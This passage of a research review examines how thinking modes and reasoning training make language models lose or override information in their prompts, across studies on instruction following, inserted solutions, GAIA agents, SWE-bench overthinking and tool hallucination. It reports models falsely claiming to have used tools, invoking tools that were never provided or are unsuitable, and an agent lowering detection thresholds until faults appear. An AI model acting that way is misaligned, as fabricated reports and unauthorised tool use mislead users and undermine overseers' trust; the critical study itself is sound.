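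The traces were also short, averaging 68 tokens for Qwen3-14B. The Qwen3 models reasoned because they were prompted to, and gpt-oss-20b ran at low effort. A model that thinks for thousands of tokens has more chances both to introduce an error and to return to the prompt and correct it.

The conflicts most resemble real use when the evidence changes after the model has reasoned. An agent may plan from one version of a customer's record, receive an updated version from a tool, and still act on the original plan. The largest model in the study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was tested on 149 such conflicts, only in separate calls. It followed the current evidence in 58.4% of answers, and in 53.4% when irrelevant paragraphs were present. It followed the evidence much more often when the evidence was true (77.9%) than when the evidence was edited and the old trace stated the original answer (38.9%), so its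 own knowledge probably contributed to the errors.

### What "context confusion" means in IndustryCode

A widely different kind of test seems to offer the missing count. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IndustryCode*, set models 579 programming tasks taken from industrial software and classified their errors. For one model, Doubao-1.6, errors of "context confusion" rose from 1.9% to 29.2% when thinking was on:

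| Type of error | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Context confusion | 1.9% | 29.2% |
| Misinterpreted problem | 15.0% | 30.4% |
| Syntax error | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| Hallucination | 8.7% | 12.4% |
| Truncation | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Reasoning failure | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| **Total** | 43.0% | 84.1% |

The 15-fold rise is hard to interpret as a rate because Zeng and colleagues do not state what these percentages are percentages of, or who or what assigned the labels. The totals don't fit either of the obvious readings. If the figures were shares of the failed tasks, with one label each, both columns should add up to about 100%. If they were shares of all tasks, the second column's total would exceed the failure rate, since the thinking model solved 27.7% of the sub-problems on average and so failed about 72%. Overlapping labels might explain the second column's total, but the first column's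 would still be too low, because the model failed about three quarters of the sub-problems without thinking.

The label "context confusion" also covers errors other than lost information. Zeng and colleagues describe it mainly as a failure to keep reasoning and explanation out of the finished code. In their example, the task includes background on a vegetation index used in satellite imaging. The model uses too much of the prompt, pasting this background into a C++ program as ordinary text, and the program won't compile.

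Their example of a misinterpreted problem comes closer to displacement. They argue that the thinking model replaced the plain integer types required by an old image format with modern fixed-width ones, because general programming habits overrode the specification. They say it made the image's height unsigned, although the format needs to allow negative heights. But the code they print declares the height as a signed 32-bit integer, so the example doesn't show the error they describe.

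With thinking, Doubao-1.6's average score across four equally weighted programming languages rose from 24.4% to 27.7%, but its score in MATLAB, one of the four, fell from 46.4% to 15.7%. A breakdown of the MATLAB errors would be more informative than the combined table.

### Distance between the information and the answer

A trace may do harm just by separating the prompt from the answer. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested this on tasks where the prompt gives a few example inputs and outputs that follow an unstated rule, and the model must produce the output for a new input. Across 16 models and nine sets of such tasks, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points compared with answering directly. The gap grew as the prompt included more examples.

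In a test of distance without reasoning, models wrote irrelevant text before answering. Some recited one to eight of Shakespeare's sonnets, and others counted down to one from a number between 50 and 400. This put about 150 to 1,200 tokens between the examples and the answer. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer, except on one set of tasks where the models often refused to do the longer countdowns.

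They also tried the reverse, keeping the reasoning but removing the distance between the examples and the answer. They collected a model's reasoning, placed it before the examples, and asked for a direct answer. Accuracy was substantially higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that distance explains only part of the effect. Even with the reasoning moved out of the way, the models did worse than when they answered directly. On two sets of tasks, irrelevant filler did less damage than real reasoning, even when the filler was longer, so something in the content of the reasoning must have hurt as well. Zheng and colleagues trace this to wrong guesses about the rule, since the models were worse at working out a rule from examples than at applying one they had been given.

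The conflict experiments support this reading. Moving a trace of about 68 tokens from before the evidence to after it lowered Qwen3-14B's evidence-following on HotpotQA by 31 points. A trace that short, less than half a sonnet, wouldn't push the evidence too far back for the model to use. The move did change which of two competing conclusions the model read last. Zheng and colleagues' reordering test changes the same thing, so it doesn't isolate the effect of distance either. The sonnets do isolate it, because they contain no rival answer, although reciting one may disturb a model in other ways.

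One of their results also indicates that the trace does not always fully displace the prompt. On MiniSCAN, a set of made-up translation tasks, the models got 16.65% of the answers right with step-by-step reasoning, but they both worked out the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.32% of cases. For some of the correct answers, the written reasoning gives a wrong rule, so the examples in the prompt must still have influenced the answer.

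Most of this work used models without a built-in thinking mode. In another test, models trained for long reasoning did no better than ordinary models answering directly, though they used about 40 times as many tokens.

### Instructions that get lost

IFEval, a common test of instruction following, has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing at least 400 words. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 of 14 models did worse on it when told to reason step by step. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

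In the cases examined, reasoning helped with some requirements, such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter six times. In the failures, the model often planned the content but neglected a simple rule, or added something helpful that the user had ruled out, such as an English translation in an answer meant to be entirely in another language.

Built-in thinking had a much smaller effect than an instruction to reason, which changes the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without built-in thinking and 90.2% with it. On ComplexBench, where the requirements depend on one another, its score was 69.8% without thinking and 69.0% with it.

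Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the instructions. Attention is a set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The researchers marked the words in each prompt that state a requirement and found that these words received less weight during the answer when the model had reasoned first. But attention weights add up to 1 over all the text so far, so a long trace will take some weight from every part of the prompt, even if the model loses no information from it. To show that the drop causes the model to disobey instructions, a researcher would have to restore the weight and see whether the model then obeyed them.

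Fu, Li and colleagues similarly report in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* that, on mathematics problems, models that reason better often follow the user's directives less well. They compared different models, so differences in training could explain the result.

#### Planning and precision

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It tested five sizes of Qwen3 on IFEval with thinking on and off, using the same weights and user prompts. With thinking on, the share of prompts on which the model met every requirement fell by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. For Qwen3-14B, 4.8% of prompts went from fail to pass and 5.4% from pass to fail.

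Thinking helped with what Senthil Kumar calls planning constraints, such as a word count or a number of sections, which require the model to keep track of the whole answer. It hurt performance on precision constraints, such as avoiding commas, writing everything in lowercase or ending with an exact phrase, where a single slip breaks the rule.

These groups come from the Qwen3 results. An instruction counted as a precision constraint only if thinking consistently made Qwen3 worse at it, so the drop in that group was guaranteed. The independent test applied the same groups to four Hunyuan models from Tencent. Thinking raised their scores on planning constraints by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered their scores on precision constraints by 5.3 to 9.6 points, so the pattern extends beyond one family of models. However, thinking did not lower the overall share of prompts answered fully correctly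 for any of the four.

Length could explain the precision losses without any forgetting, because a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. Senthil Kumar checked this for Qwen3 by keeping only those cases where the answers with and without thinking had a similar number of words:

| Maximum difference in length | Share of cases kept | Planning constraints | Precision constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
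| No limit | 100% | +5.3 points | −8.5 points |
| 30% | 58% | +4.5 points | −1.6 points |
| 20% | 43% | +3.6 points | −1.8 points |
| 10% | 24% | +4.7 points | −2.3 points |

When length is matched, about three quarters of the precision loss disappears and most of the planning gain remains. But this control may remove too much. If the user asks for the response to end with an exact phrase and the model adds three paragraphs after it, the extra length is the failure, and matching on length excludes that case. The loss from thinking, rather than from length alone, is probably between 2 and 8.5 points.

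Some of the switches may also be noise. Senthil Kumar took cases that had passed in one mode and failed in the other, copied the model's internal activity on the prompt from the passing run into the failing one, and let the model answer again. In 52% of the 156 precision cases that had failed only with thinking on, at least one such change turned the failure into a pass. He interprets this as a sign that the prompt's representation already contained what the model needed. But Qwen3 computes its activity at each token from only that token and the ones before it. The two versions of the prompt are identical until the end, where the non-thinking version adds an empty thinking block, so the copied activity should have been almost the same as what it replaced. If so, tiny rounding differences were enough to reverse many of these failures, and these failures are weak evidence about the effect of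 thinking.

The traces give little sign that the models had forgotten the rules. Senthil Kumar used a search-ranking model to score how closely each trace addressed the instruction. For planning constraints, the average score was 2.82 in the 39 cases where thinking turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 0.99 where the model succeeded both with and without thinking. A second measure gave different results for precision constraints, so the scores are only a rough guide.

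In one case, a user asks Qwen3-4B for a rubric to evaluate a new employee and says that the letter "i" must appear fewer than six times. In its reasoning trace, the model restates the rule, goes through the planned headings letter by letter, and counts five. The finished rubric contains 69 instances of the letter and ends with a note that the count is 5. The model kept track of the instruction throughout the trace, but it relied on the trace's false count instead of the text it had written.

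## The view that thinking makes the model search for or infer what it was given

A model can keep supplied information in view and still not treat it as settled. In the shop example, the assistant sets out to confirm order number 48213 and ends up cancelling 48377. On this view, the loss happens in four steps:

1. The model treats a value that the user has already settled as a claim that needs checking.
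2. It generates alternatives, such as another order by the same customer.
3. It searches for evidence about them, or reasons about which is most likely.
4. It acts on one of the alternatives.

Hu and colleagues describe reasoning in general as a similar loop, in which the model proposes hypotheses, develops one, checks it, and then revises it or stops. They attribute overthinking to a failure to control or end this loop. But their survey also cites work in which rechecking mostly confirmed the answer the model already had. A model can therefore propose, develop and check hypotheses often with little harm. Abandonment happens only when the model revises, so a study that counts searches or second thoughts has not yet shown that the model abandoned anything.

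### Correct solutions inserted into the reasoning

If models tend to reopen settled questions, they should sometimes reject a correct answer that someone hands to them. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, tested this on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They used three open models with 1.5, 7 and 70 billion parameters. The two larger ones had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1, and the smallest, DeepScaleR, by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards right answers. The procedure was as follows:

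1. The model works on a problem and writes a full reasoning trace.
2. The researchers divide the trace into separate thoughts wherever the model wrote "Wait" or "Alternatively".
3. They cut the trace after each thought and insert the correct solution, with its working and final answer. The word "Alternatively" comes first, so that the solution reads like the model's own next idea. They also insert it at the very start, before the model has had any thoughts.
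4. The model continues from there.

All the models often kept reasoning at length after the solution was inserted, whereas a model that recognised it would stop and give the answer. Sometimes they rejected the solution. On one problem, DeepScaleR nearly always finished with a wrong answer even though the right one was in its trace. On another, a model accepted the correct answer, 315, almost 3,000 tokens after the insertion, and only with the remark that it might be right "given the time I have". The researchers saw a model settle into accepting the solution quickly and consistently in only two cases.

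This is the most direct evidence that thinking models reopen questions they already have the answer to, but it doesn't strictly show them abandoning information given in the prompt. The solution was in the trace rather than the user's prompt, and it looked like one of several ideas. It lacked the authority of an order number typed by a customer because nothing indicated that it came from a reliable source, and a reasoning model should check new ideas.

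Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues also don't report what share of the inserted solutions the models rejected or how much the insertions raised accuracy. They do report, for each problem, how many tokens the models wrote after the insertion. If a model went from solving 30% of the problems to solving 80%, for example, it would have made good use of most of the solutions and still have produced several striking refusals.

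It is also hard to call the refusals a defect, because the same tendency not to trust inserted claims let the models in Zhou and colleagues' test recover from false corrections. To find out whether models reject inserted solutions too often, a researcher would have to insert right and wrong ones at the same points and compare how often the model accepts each.

### Resuming thought after a signal to stop

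Hu and colleagues write that models bypass instructions to answer directly or discard correct answers, and they cite this work and two others. Neither of the other two supplied an answer, and both give reasons to think that resuming is often sensible.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, filled in the model's thinking block in advance with a single sentence stating that it had finished thinking. They then counted the responses in which the model reasoned anyway, for instance by writing "wait" or "let me check" in its visible answer. The shares below follow from their counts for three sets of mathematics problems, from the easiest to the hardest:

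| Problems | Number | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 26.5% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| MATH500 | 500 | 76.4% | 16.8% | 50.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 93.3% | 60.0% | 86.7% |

All three models resumed far more often on hard problems. The sentence they disregarded was false, because they had not thought about the problem. Some of the answers they gave without thinking were close but wrong. For example, QwQ-32B answered 16 litres instead of 15 when asked how much water was in a mixture of two drinks. When QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B resumed, their accuracy stayed close to normal.

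The models also attended more to the question when they resumed reasoning. In QwQ-32B, the question received 14.8% of the attention before a response with reasoning and 11.9% before one without. The sentence about having finished received less attention when the model resumed. If reasoning models tended to turn away from the prompt, the question should have received less attention when they resumed, although harder questions may attract more attention for reasons unrelated to thinking.

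Zhu and colleagues then blocked the models' attention to the question while they wrote their responses. On GSM8K, this stopped the reasoning in 13.5% to 25.7% of the cases where a model had resumed it. QwQ-32B answered only 16 of its 47 affected problems correctly. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the suppressed reasoning was useful, but the evidence is weak because a model that can't attend to the question would probably do worse with or without reasoning.

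In *Thought Manipulation*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) put a hint in the thinking block instead. A smaller model wrote the hint and was told to list the key points for solving the problem, without calculations or a final answer. On 100 problems from MATH-500, QwQ-32B's responses contained 89 to 171 further end-of-thinking markers, depending on which model wrote the hint. These aren't percentages, since one response can contain several markers. For two models distilled from R1 (trained to imitate its output), the count was 0 to 3.

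One of those distilled models, the 14-billion-parameter one, resumed thinking on half of the MATH500 problems in Zhu and colleagues' test. The results are compatible because Liu and colleagues counted only formal thinking blocks, whereas Zhu and colleagues counted any reasoning in the response. A model can leave its thinking block closed and continue reasoning in its answer, so researchers who look only for the thinking markers will miss some of the cases where it resumes.

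Accuracy fell more in the distilled models, which accepted the hints and continued, than in QwQ-32B, which started thinking again. Across four sets of problems, the distilled models' average performance fell by 4.5% to 20.4%, depending on the source of the hints, compared with 0.8% to 7.2% for QwQ-32B. The hints left all the calculation to be done, and a model that started thinking again was better able to do it.

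### Qwen3 agents on GAIA

With real tools, a model that reopens a question can act on its doubts. Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026), in *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, studied this on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that often require web searches, calculations or reading a file. They used the 165 questions of its validation set. The paper exists in two versions, and the later one has the title *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*

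In the first version, a single Qwen3 model takes turns in several roles. As planner it decides what to do next, and it can hand work to itself as a web searcher, a programmer or a keeper of notes. The researchers turned thinking off, on for the planner only, or on for every role:

| Model | Thinking off | Planner only | Every role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 16.4% | 18.2% | 15.8% |
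| Qwen3-8B | 10.3% | 12.7% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.6% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 20.6% | 23.0% |

Thinking in every role lowered three of the five scores and raised two. Together, the five models answered 137 of 825 questions correctly with thinking off, 135 with thinking in the planner, and 140 with thinking in every role. The largest model's loss in the last column is four questions, which could easily be noise.

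The second version uses different software, in which an orchestrator model plans the work and passes tasks to sub-agents that each do one job. Thinking clearly helped here, with Qwen3-8B scoring 12.7% with thinking off, 15.8% with thinking only in the sub-agents, 23.0% with thinking only in the orchestrator, and 24.8% with thinking in both.

The two versions also report different effects of thinking on searching. In the first, thinking raised the total number of tool calls for every size of model. In the second, a thinking orchestrator made roughly half as many tool calls as one that did not think, because better planning made later corrections unnecessary. Whether thinking makes a model search more therefore depends partly on the program around it.

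#### How thinking spoiled individual questions

Żywot and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered correctly without thinking and incorrectly with it. The second version describes three kinds of failure:

- **Skipped tools.** The model tries to do a calculation in its trace and gives a confident wrong answer, where the non-thinking model runs a program.
- **Corrupted queries.** The model searches for confirmation of a guess, as in the case described earlier.
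- **Giving up before searching.** The model reasons that an online document is out of reach and returns a disclaimer without having tried to find it.

These are examples, without counts of how often each problem occurs. Only the corrupted queries fit the idea that the model searches for alternatives to what it has, because a model that skips a tool or gives up early searches too little. In one such case, from the first version, a question gave the positions of houses along a road and asked how many mobile phone towers they needed. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B passed the positions to a program and correctly answered 3. With thinking, it made no tool call and answered 0.

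The first version prints the search queries for some failures, so readers can follow one failure step by step. The question gives the accession number of a Whitney Museum photograph of a person holding a book, and asks which military unit the book's author joined in 1813.

Without thinking, Qwen3-32B used three searches to look up the accession number, then the book in the photograph, and then the unit that Carl von Clausewitz joined in 1813. Its answer, the Russian-German Legion, was correct.

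With thinking, the model's first two searches also contained the accession number. Its third was for a book by Erik Prince, the founder of the security company Blackwater, and its fourth was for Prince's military unit in 1813. It later repeated that search, then looked up the year of Prince's birth. Its last three searches were for American military units of 1813. It reached the limit of 15 tool calls without giving an answer.

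The year in the question was enough to rule out the founder of a modern company. The model included the year in query after query but didn't use it to reject a candidate it had found or inferred along the way. This is a small example of the proposed mechanism, in which a supplied fact stays in the text but no longer constrains the answer. A single pair of runs can't show that thinking was responsible.

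In another case, thinking increased Qwen3-4B's searches from two to seven. The question was about a Polish actor, but from the second search on, the model kept returning to Richard Lewis, an American actor the question didn't mention, and it answered "Richard".

However, GAIA can't test the view directly, because its questions are designed so that the prompt doesn't contain the answer. A model has to search, and an unnecessary search isn't an attempt to look up something the user already provided. The closest thing to a replaced identifier in the study happened with thinking off. Qwen3-8B had the correct value of an identifier in memory and solved the problem when it had no tools. When it had tools, a web search returned an incorrect value, and the model's program used that instead. Evidently, a search tool can lead a model to replace a correct value with a wrong one even with thinking off.

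### Software agents and an overthinking score

An older study looked for a related habit, that of relying on reasoning when evidence is available. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, gave 19 models real software bugs from a collection called SWE-bench Verified. The models could read code, edit files and run tests, and the researchers recorded each attempt as a trajectory, a log of the model's actions and the results. They analysed about 4,000 of these. (The paper gives the number as 4,018 in some places and 3,908 in others.)

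They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. This is nearly the reverse of over-searching. It can still involve abandonment, since test results and error messages are part of the model's input once they come back. The study looked for three patterns:

- **Analysis paralysis.** The model writes ever more elaborate plans and makes little progress in carrying them out.
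- **Rogue actions.** After an error, the model issues several dependent actions at once without waiting to see whether each one works.
- **Premature disengagement.** The model stops because it predicts that the problem is solved, or can't be solved, without testing the prediction.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each trajectory from 0 (the model responds properly to feedback) to 10 (the model is completely detached from it). Claude received no information about whether the fix had worked. Four experts also scored 20 trajectories, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

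Reasoning models scored 3.5 on average, and other models scored 2.2. In a separate regression for each group, one extra point on the scale corresponded to a drop in the share of bugs solved of about 8 percentage points for reasoning models and 16 for the others.

#### Whether the correlation shows a cause

The regressions compare models that differ in much more than their overthinking scores. Smaller models had higher scores, and they also fix fewer bugs because they are worse at programming. This could produce a strong correlation even if overthinking did no harm.

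The score also reflects signs that a run is going badly. The instructions to Claude define a rogue action as one that follows setbacks, and a difficult bug causes more setbacks. Giving up early usually means failing the task. Hiding the final result from the judge removes one source of bias, but the judge can still see much of the result in the trajectory.

The best test within the study compares OpenAI's o1 at two levels of reasoning effort. If thinking caused the behaviour that the "overthinking" score measures, more effort should raise the score. Instead, o1's average score fell from 2.77 at low effort to 2.43 at high effort, while the share of bugs it solved rose from 21.0% to 29.1%. Cuadron and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts the usual view, though they describe the low-effort score as 35% higher when the two averages differ by 14%.

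Comparisons between related models are mixed. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 2.28, and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.31. DeepSeek's R1 scored about the same as V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. But across several model sizes, Qwen models distilled from R1 averaged 6.7, while ordinary Qwen2.5 models averaged 5.0.

The way a model issues its commands made a larger difference than effort did. When o1, still at high effort, used OpenAI's built-in format for tool calls instead of writing its actions as text, its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and the share of bugs it solved rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Some of the apparent preference for reasoning over action may have been trouble with the format.

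The study's proposed remedy is to run o1 several times at low effort and keep the trajectory with the lowest overthinking score:

| Method | Bugs solved | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run, low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Best-scored of two runs, low effort | 27.3% | $800 |
| Best-scored of three runs, low effort | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One run, high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

Choosing at random between two low-effort runs would solve about 21% of the bugs, so the score does help identify the better attempt. But it would help just as much if it measured a symptom of failure rather than a cause. Choosing between runs doesn't change how the model thinks, so the method's success is not evidence that thinking less would have made the failed runs succeed.

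### Two tables of thresholds

The most recent evidence comes from *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent running on GPT 5.6 terra, an OpenAI model. The agent looked for faults such as dropouts and clipping in synthetic recordings from the inside of an electric car. It used small programs that measure a recording and compare the measurements with thresholds. A file in its workspace listed the correct thresholds, and the researchers could check whether the agent used them.

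The agent did not have to read the file, but it did so in all 80 runs (ten for each of eight tasks), and the thresholds reached the programs unaltered. Its results were almost perfect. When the researchers withheld the file, the agent invented thresholds, and if it found no fault, it sometimes lowered them until faults appeared. So the agent could infer values, but it didn't do so when it had been given them.

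One task required the agent to reject a claim in the prompt, so a model that never questioned its prompt would fail it every time. The user wrote that a colleague was convinced a recording was corrupted, but the recording was clean. The agent reached the right conclusion in all ten runs when it had the correct thresholds. It did so in only three when it had the same programs and instructions for using them but not the correct thresholds.

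The researchers then added a corrupted copy of the thresholds to the agent's memory, a second file that it could consult. They ran three of the tasks ten times each under three conditions:

| Condition | Correct table only | Corrupted table only | Both tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions mention both sources equally | 25 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Same instructions, higher reasoning effort | 17 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
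| Instructions name the correct source first | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Higher effort increased the number of runs in which the agent looked in both places from 1 to 11, a rise too large to put down to chance. This is what the first three steps of the proposed mechanism predict. Instead of taking the first table it found, the agent treated the choice as open and looked for an alternative. The number of runs in which it used the corrupted table at all rose from 5 to 13.

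The fourth step is missing, because the scores did not change with higher effort. The additional consultation neither misled the agent nor helped it. The number of runs that relied on the corrupted table alone fell from 4 to 2, a difference too small to interpret. Naming the correct source first did raise the scores, to the level the agent had reached without a conflicting table.

Checking both sources was also reasonable in this experiment, because the instructions gave them equal standing and nothing indicated in advance which was right. When a customer types an order number, there is no such doubt about which value to use. A test of that situation would give the agent one clearly authoritative value, make a conflicting value available, and count how often higher effort makes the agent act on the conflicting one.

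## The view that training for reasoning weakens restraint with tools

The explanations so far concern what happens while a model thinks, but the cause may also lie earlier, in the training that teaches it to reason. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) argue that this training makes models worse at refraining from tool calls when none of their tools can do the job. Here the information given in the prompt is the list of tools, and the failure resembles the shop assistant's call to `cancel_by_email`, a function its prompt never listed.

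### Requests that no tool can fulfil

Yin and colleagues built a benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, from 296 tools covering areas such as transport, finance and healthcare. ChatGPT-4o wrote two requests for each tool, and human reviewers removed any that a model could partly answer from memory. The tested model never gets the tool it needs:

- **No tool available.** A user asks the model to find a restaurant's address with the `get_restaurant_address` tool, but the prompt lists no tools. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".
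- **Only an unsuitable tool available.** A user wants a vehicle rerouted onto Highway 101, and the only listed tool updates sensor calibration. The same model called it, explaining that calibration would help with navigation.

The right response is to say that the necessary tool is missing. DeepSeek's R1 judged the responses and counted a hallucination if the tested model used or claimed to have a missing tool, used the unsuitable tool, or answered directly, since any direct answer had to be made up.

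### Three ways of adding reasoning

In the main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that require tool calls. The method, known as GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times. Attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, and training makes it more or less likely according to its advantage,

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where r̄ is the average reward of the group. (A common variant also divides by the group's standard deviation.) As the model got better at SynTool, its hallucination rates climbed from 34.8% to 90.2% with no tool and from 54.7% to 100% with an unsuitable one.

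To test whether the model had merely picked up a habit of calling tools, they trained it instead on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without tools. Both hallucination rates rose again, though the paper shows them only as curves.

The remaining comparisons involved no new training. Yin and colleagues switched thinking on in two Qwen3 models, and they compared ordinary models with separate reasoning versions:

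| Comparison | No tool available | Only an unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after training on SynTool | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Qwen 7B model distilled from R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, Instruct and Thinking versions | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
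| Qwen3-235B, Instruct and Thinking versions | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, Instruct and Thinking versions | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

Every rate goes up, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But only the two rows with thinking off and on compare models with the same weights, and most of their increases are small. With 296 requests per condition, thinking added 4 hallucinations for Qwen3-8B and 11 for Qwen3-32B when there was no tool. When there was an unsuitable tool, it added 61 for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Qwen3-32B. If the runs with thinking off and on are treated as separate samples, only the increase of 61 is clearly too large to be due to chance. The instructions may have changed too, because the paper gives different prompts for reasoning and non-reasoning models in the unsuitable-tool condition.

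In an informal test on the forum LessWrong, *how do you know an llm actually used its tools*, Qwen3-32B was asked for Apple's stock price with no tools available. In its reasoning trace, it wrote that it needed `get_stock_price`, set out to check whether it had that tool, and answered "Yes". But Llama 4 Scout, which has no thinking mode, falsely claimed to have used tools just as often in the same test.

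### Changes inside the model

Yin and colleagues also looked for damage inside the model trained on mathematics. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same inputs. Suppose both the old and the new model read the same m prompts. The activity of one layer gives a matrix X for the old model and Y for the new one, with a row for each prompt. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then record how similar each pair of prompts looks to each model, and

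CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly the two sets of similarities vary together, so CKA behaves much like a correlation. CKA is 1 if the layer still arranges the prompts the same way and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

CKA stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for the benchmark's tool requests. Yin and colleagues call this a collapse of the representations that tool reliability depends on.

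The paper's own appendix weakens that interpretation. It applies the same measure, CKA, to the model trained on SynTool, which hallucinated on nearly every request. CKA fell to about 0.86 to 0.88 in the first few layers for both tool tasks and mathematics problems, and the two curves stayed close together. The training that did the most harm to restraint therefore changed the representations of tool tasks about as much as those of mathematics problems. A drop in CKA also shows only that a representation changed, and learning a useful skill would change it too.

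In another analysis, they trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity whether a response was correct or hallucinated. The classifiers did best on the later layers of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Their score there exceeded 0.14, which corresponds to just over 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This signal is weak, and it doesn't show what causes the failure.

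### Prompting and preference training

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model trained on SynTool. The first was a sentence in the prompt forbidding any tool that was not explicitly provided. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. In pairs where the tool was missing, the better response acknowledged this and the worse one contained an invented call. To keep the model from learning to refuse everything, they also included pairs where the tool was present and the better response used it, while the worse one was a refusal.

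| Model | No tool available | Only an unsuitable tool | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on SynTool | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With the added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The instruction had almost no effect. DPO removed more than a quarter of the hallucinations but also reduced the reward by about a quarter, and the model still hallucinated more than it had before any of this training. Yin and colleagues conclude that reliability and capability trade off against each other, but they tested only one preference dataset and one model, which isn't enough to show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

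### Whether reasoning or the reward is to blame

The training experiments show that reinforcement learning raised the hallucination rate, since the model was otherwise the same before and after, but they don't show that reasoning caused the increase. Neither SynTool nor GSM8K contains a case where the model should decline. In SynTool, the listed tools can solve every task, so a model that always calls one is never wrong to do so, and every GSM8K problem has a numerical answer.

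If only right answers earn a reward, declining earns 0, so its advantage is −r̄, where r̄ is the group's mean reward. This is negative whenever another attempt in the group succeeded, and zero otherwise. Such training can therefore make declining less likely but never more likely, whether or not the model reasons first.

Ravikumar (2026) makes this case in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* without new experiments. The paper argues that mathematics training teaches models to always produce an answer, and that they keep doing so when they should decline a request. It treats Yin and colleagues' result as one of three findings that point to the same missing ability, knowing when to decline, and calls for benchmarks to give some credit for declining, which now earns none.

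Yin and colleagues interpret their ablations as tying the effect to reasoning more than to reinforcement learning in general. But the models compared reached rewards of 0.28 and 0.45, so they had not learned the task equally well. A revised text says that hallucination is "associated" with reasoning, while the abstract published in the ACL conference proceedings in July 2026 still describes a causal relationship.

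A better test changes the reward while still training the model to reason. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran such a test on mathematics in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one copy on ordinary competition problems. For another, they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. Both copies had the same instruction to say "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer.

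| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems (UMWP), share refused | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware), share refused | 9% | 99% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| AMC 2023, accuracy | 57% | 50% |

In one unanswerable problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, but the problem doesn't give the list's starting point or length. A model with ordinary training assumed 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained with unanswerable problems worked out that many lists would fit and answered that it didn't know. Both reasoned at length, so long reasoning does not by itself make a model invent missing information. Training with unanswerable problems does seem to require a sufficiently capable model, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model still refused only 4%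 of the unanswerable word problems after the same training.

Zhou, Zeng and colleagues ran a similar test with tools in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for more information and saying it can't help. One reward favoured the right choice. The other, called TRUST, also depended on how much more certain the model was of the right choice than of a wrong one.

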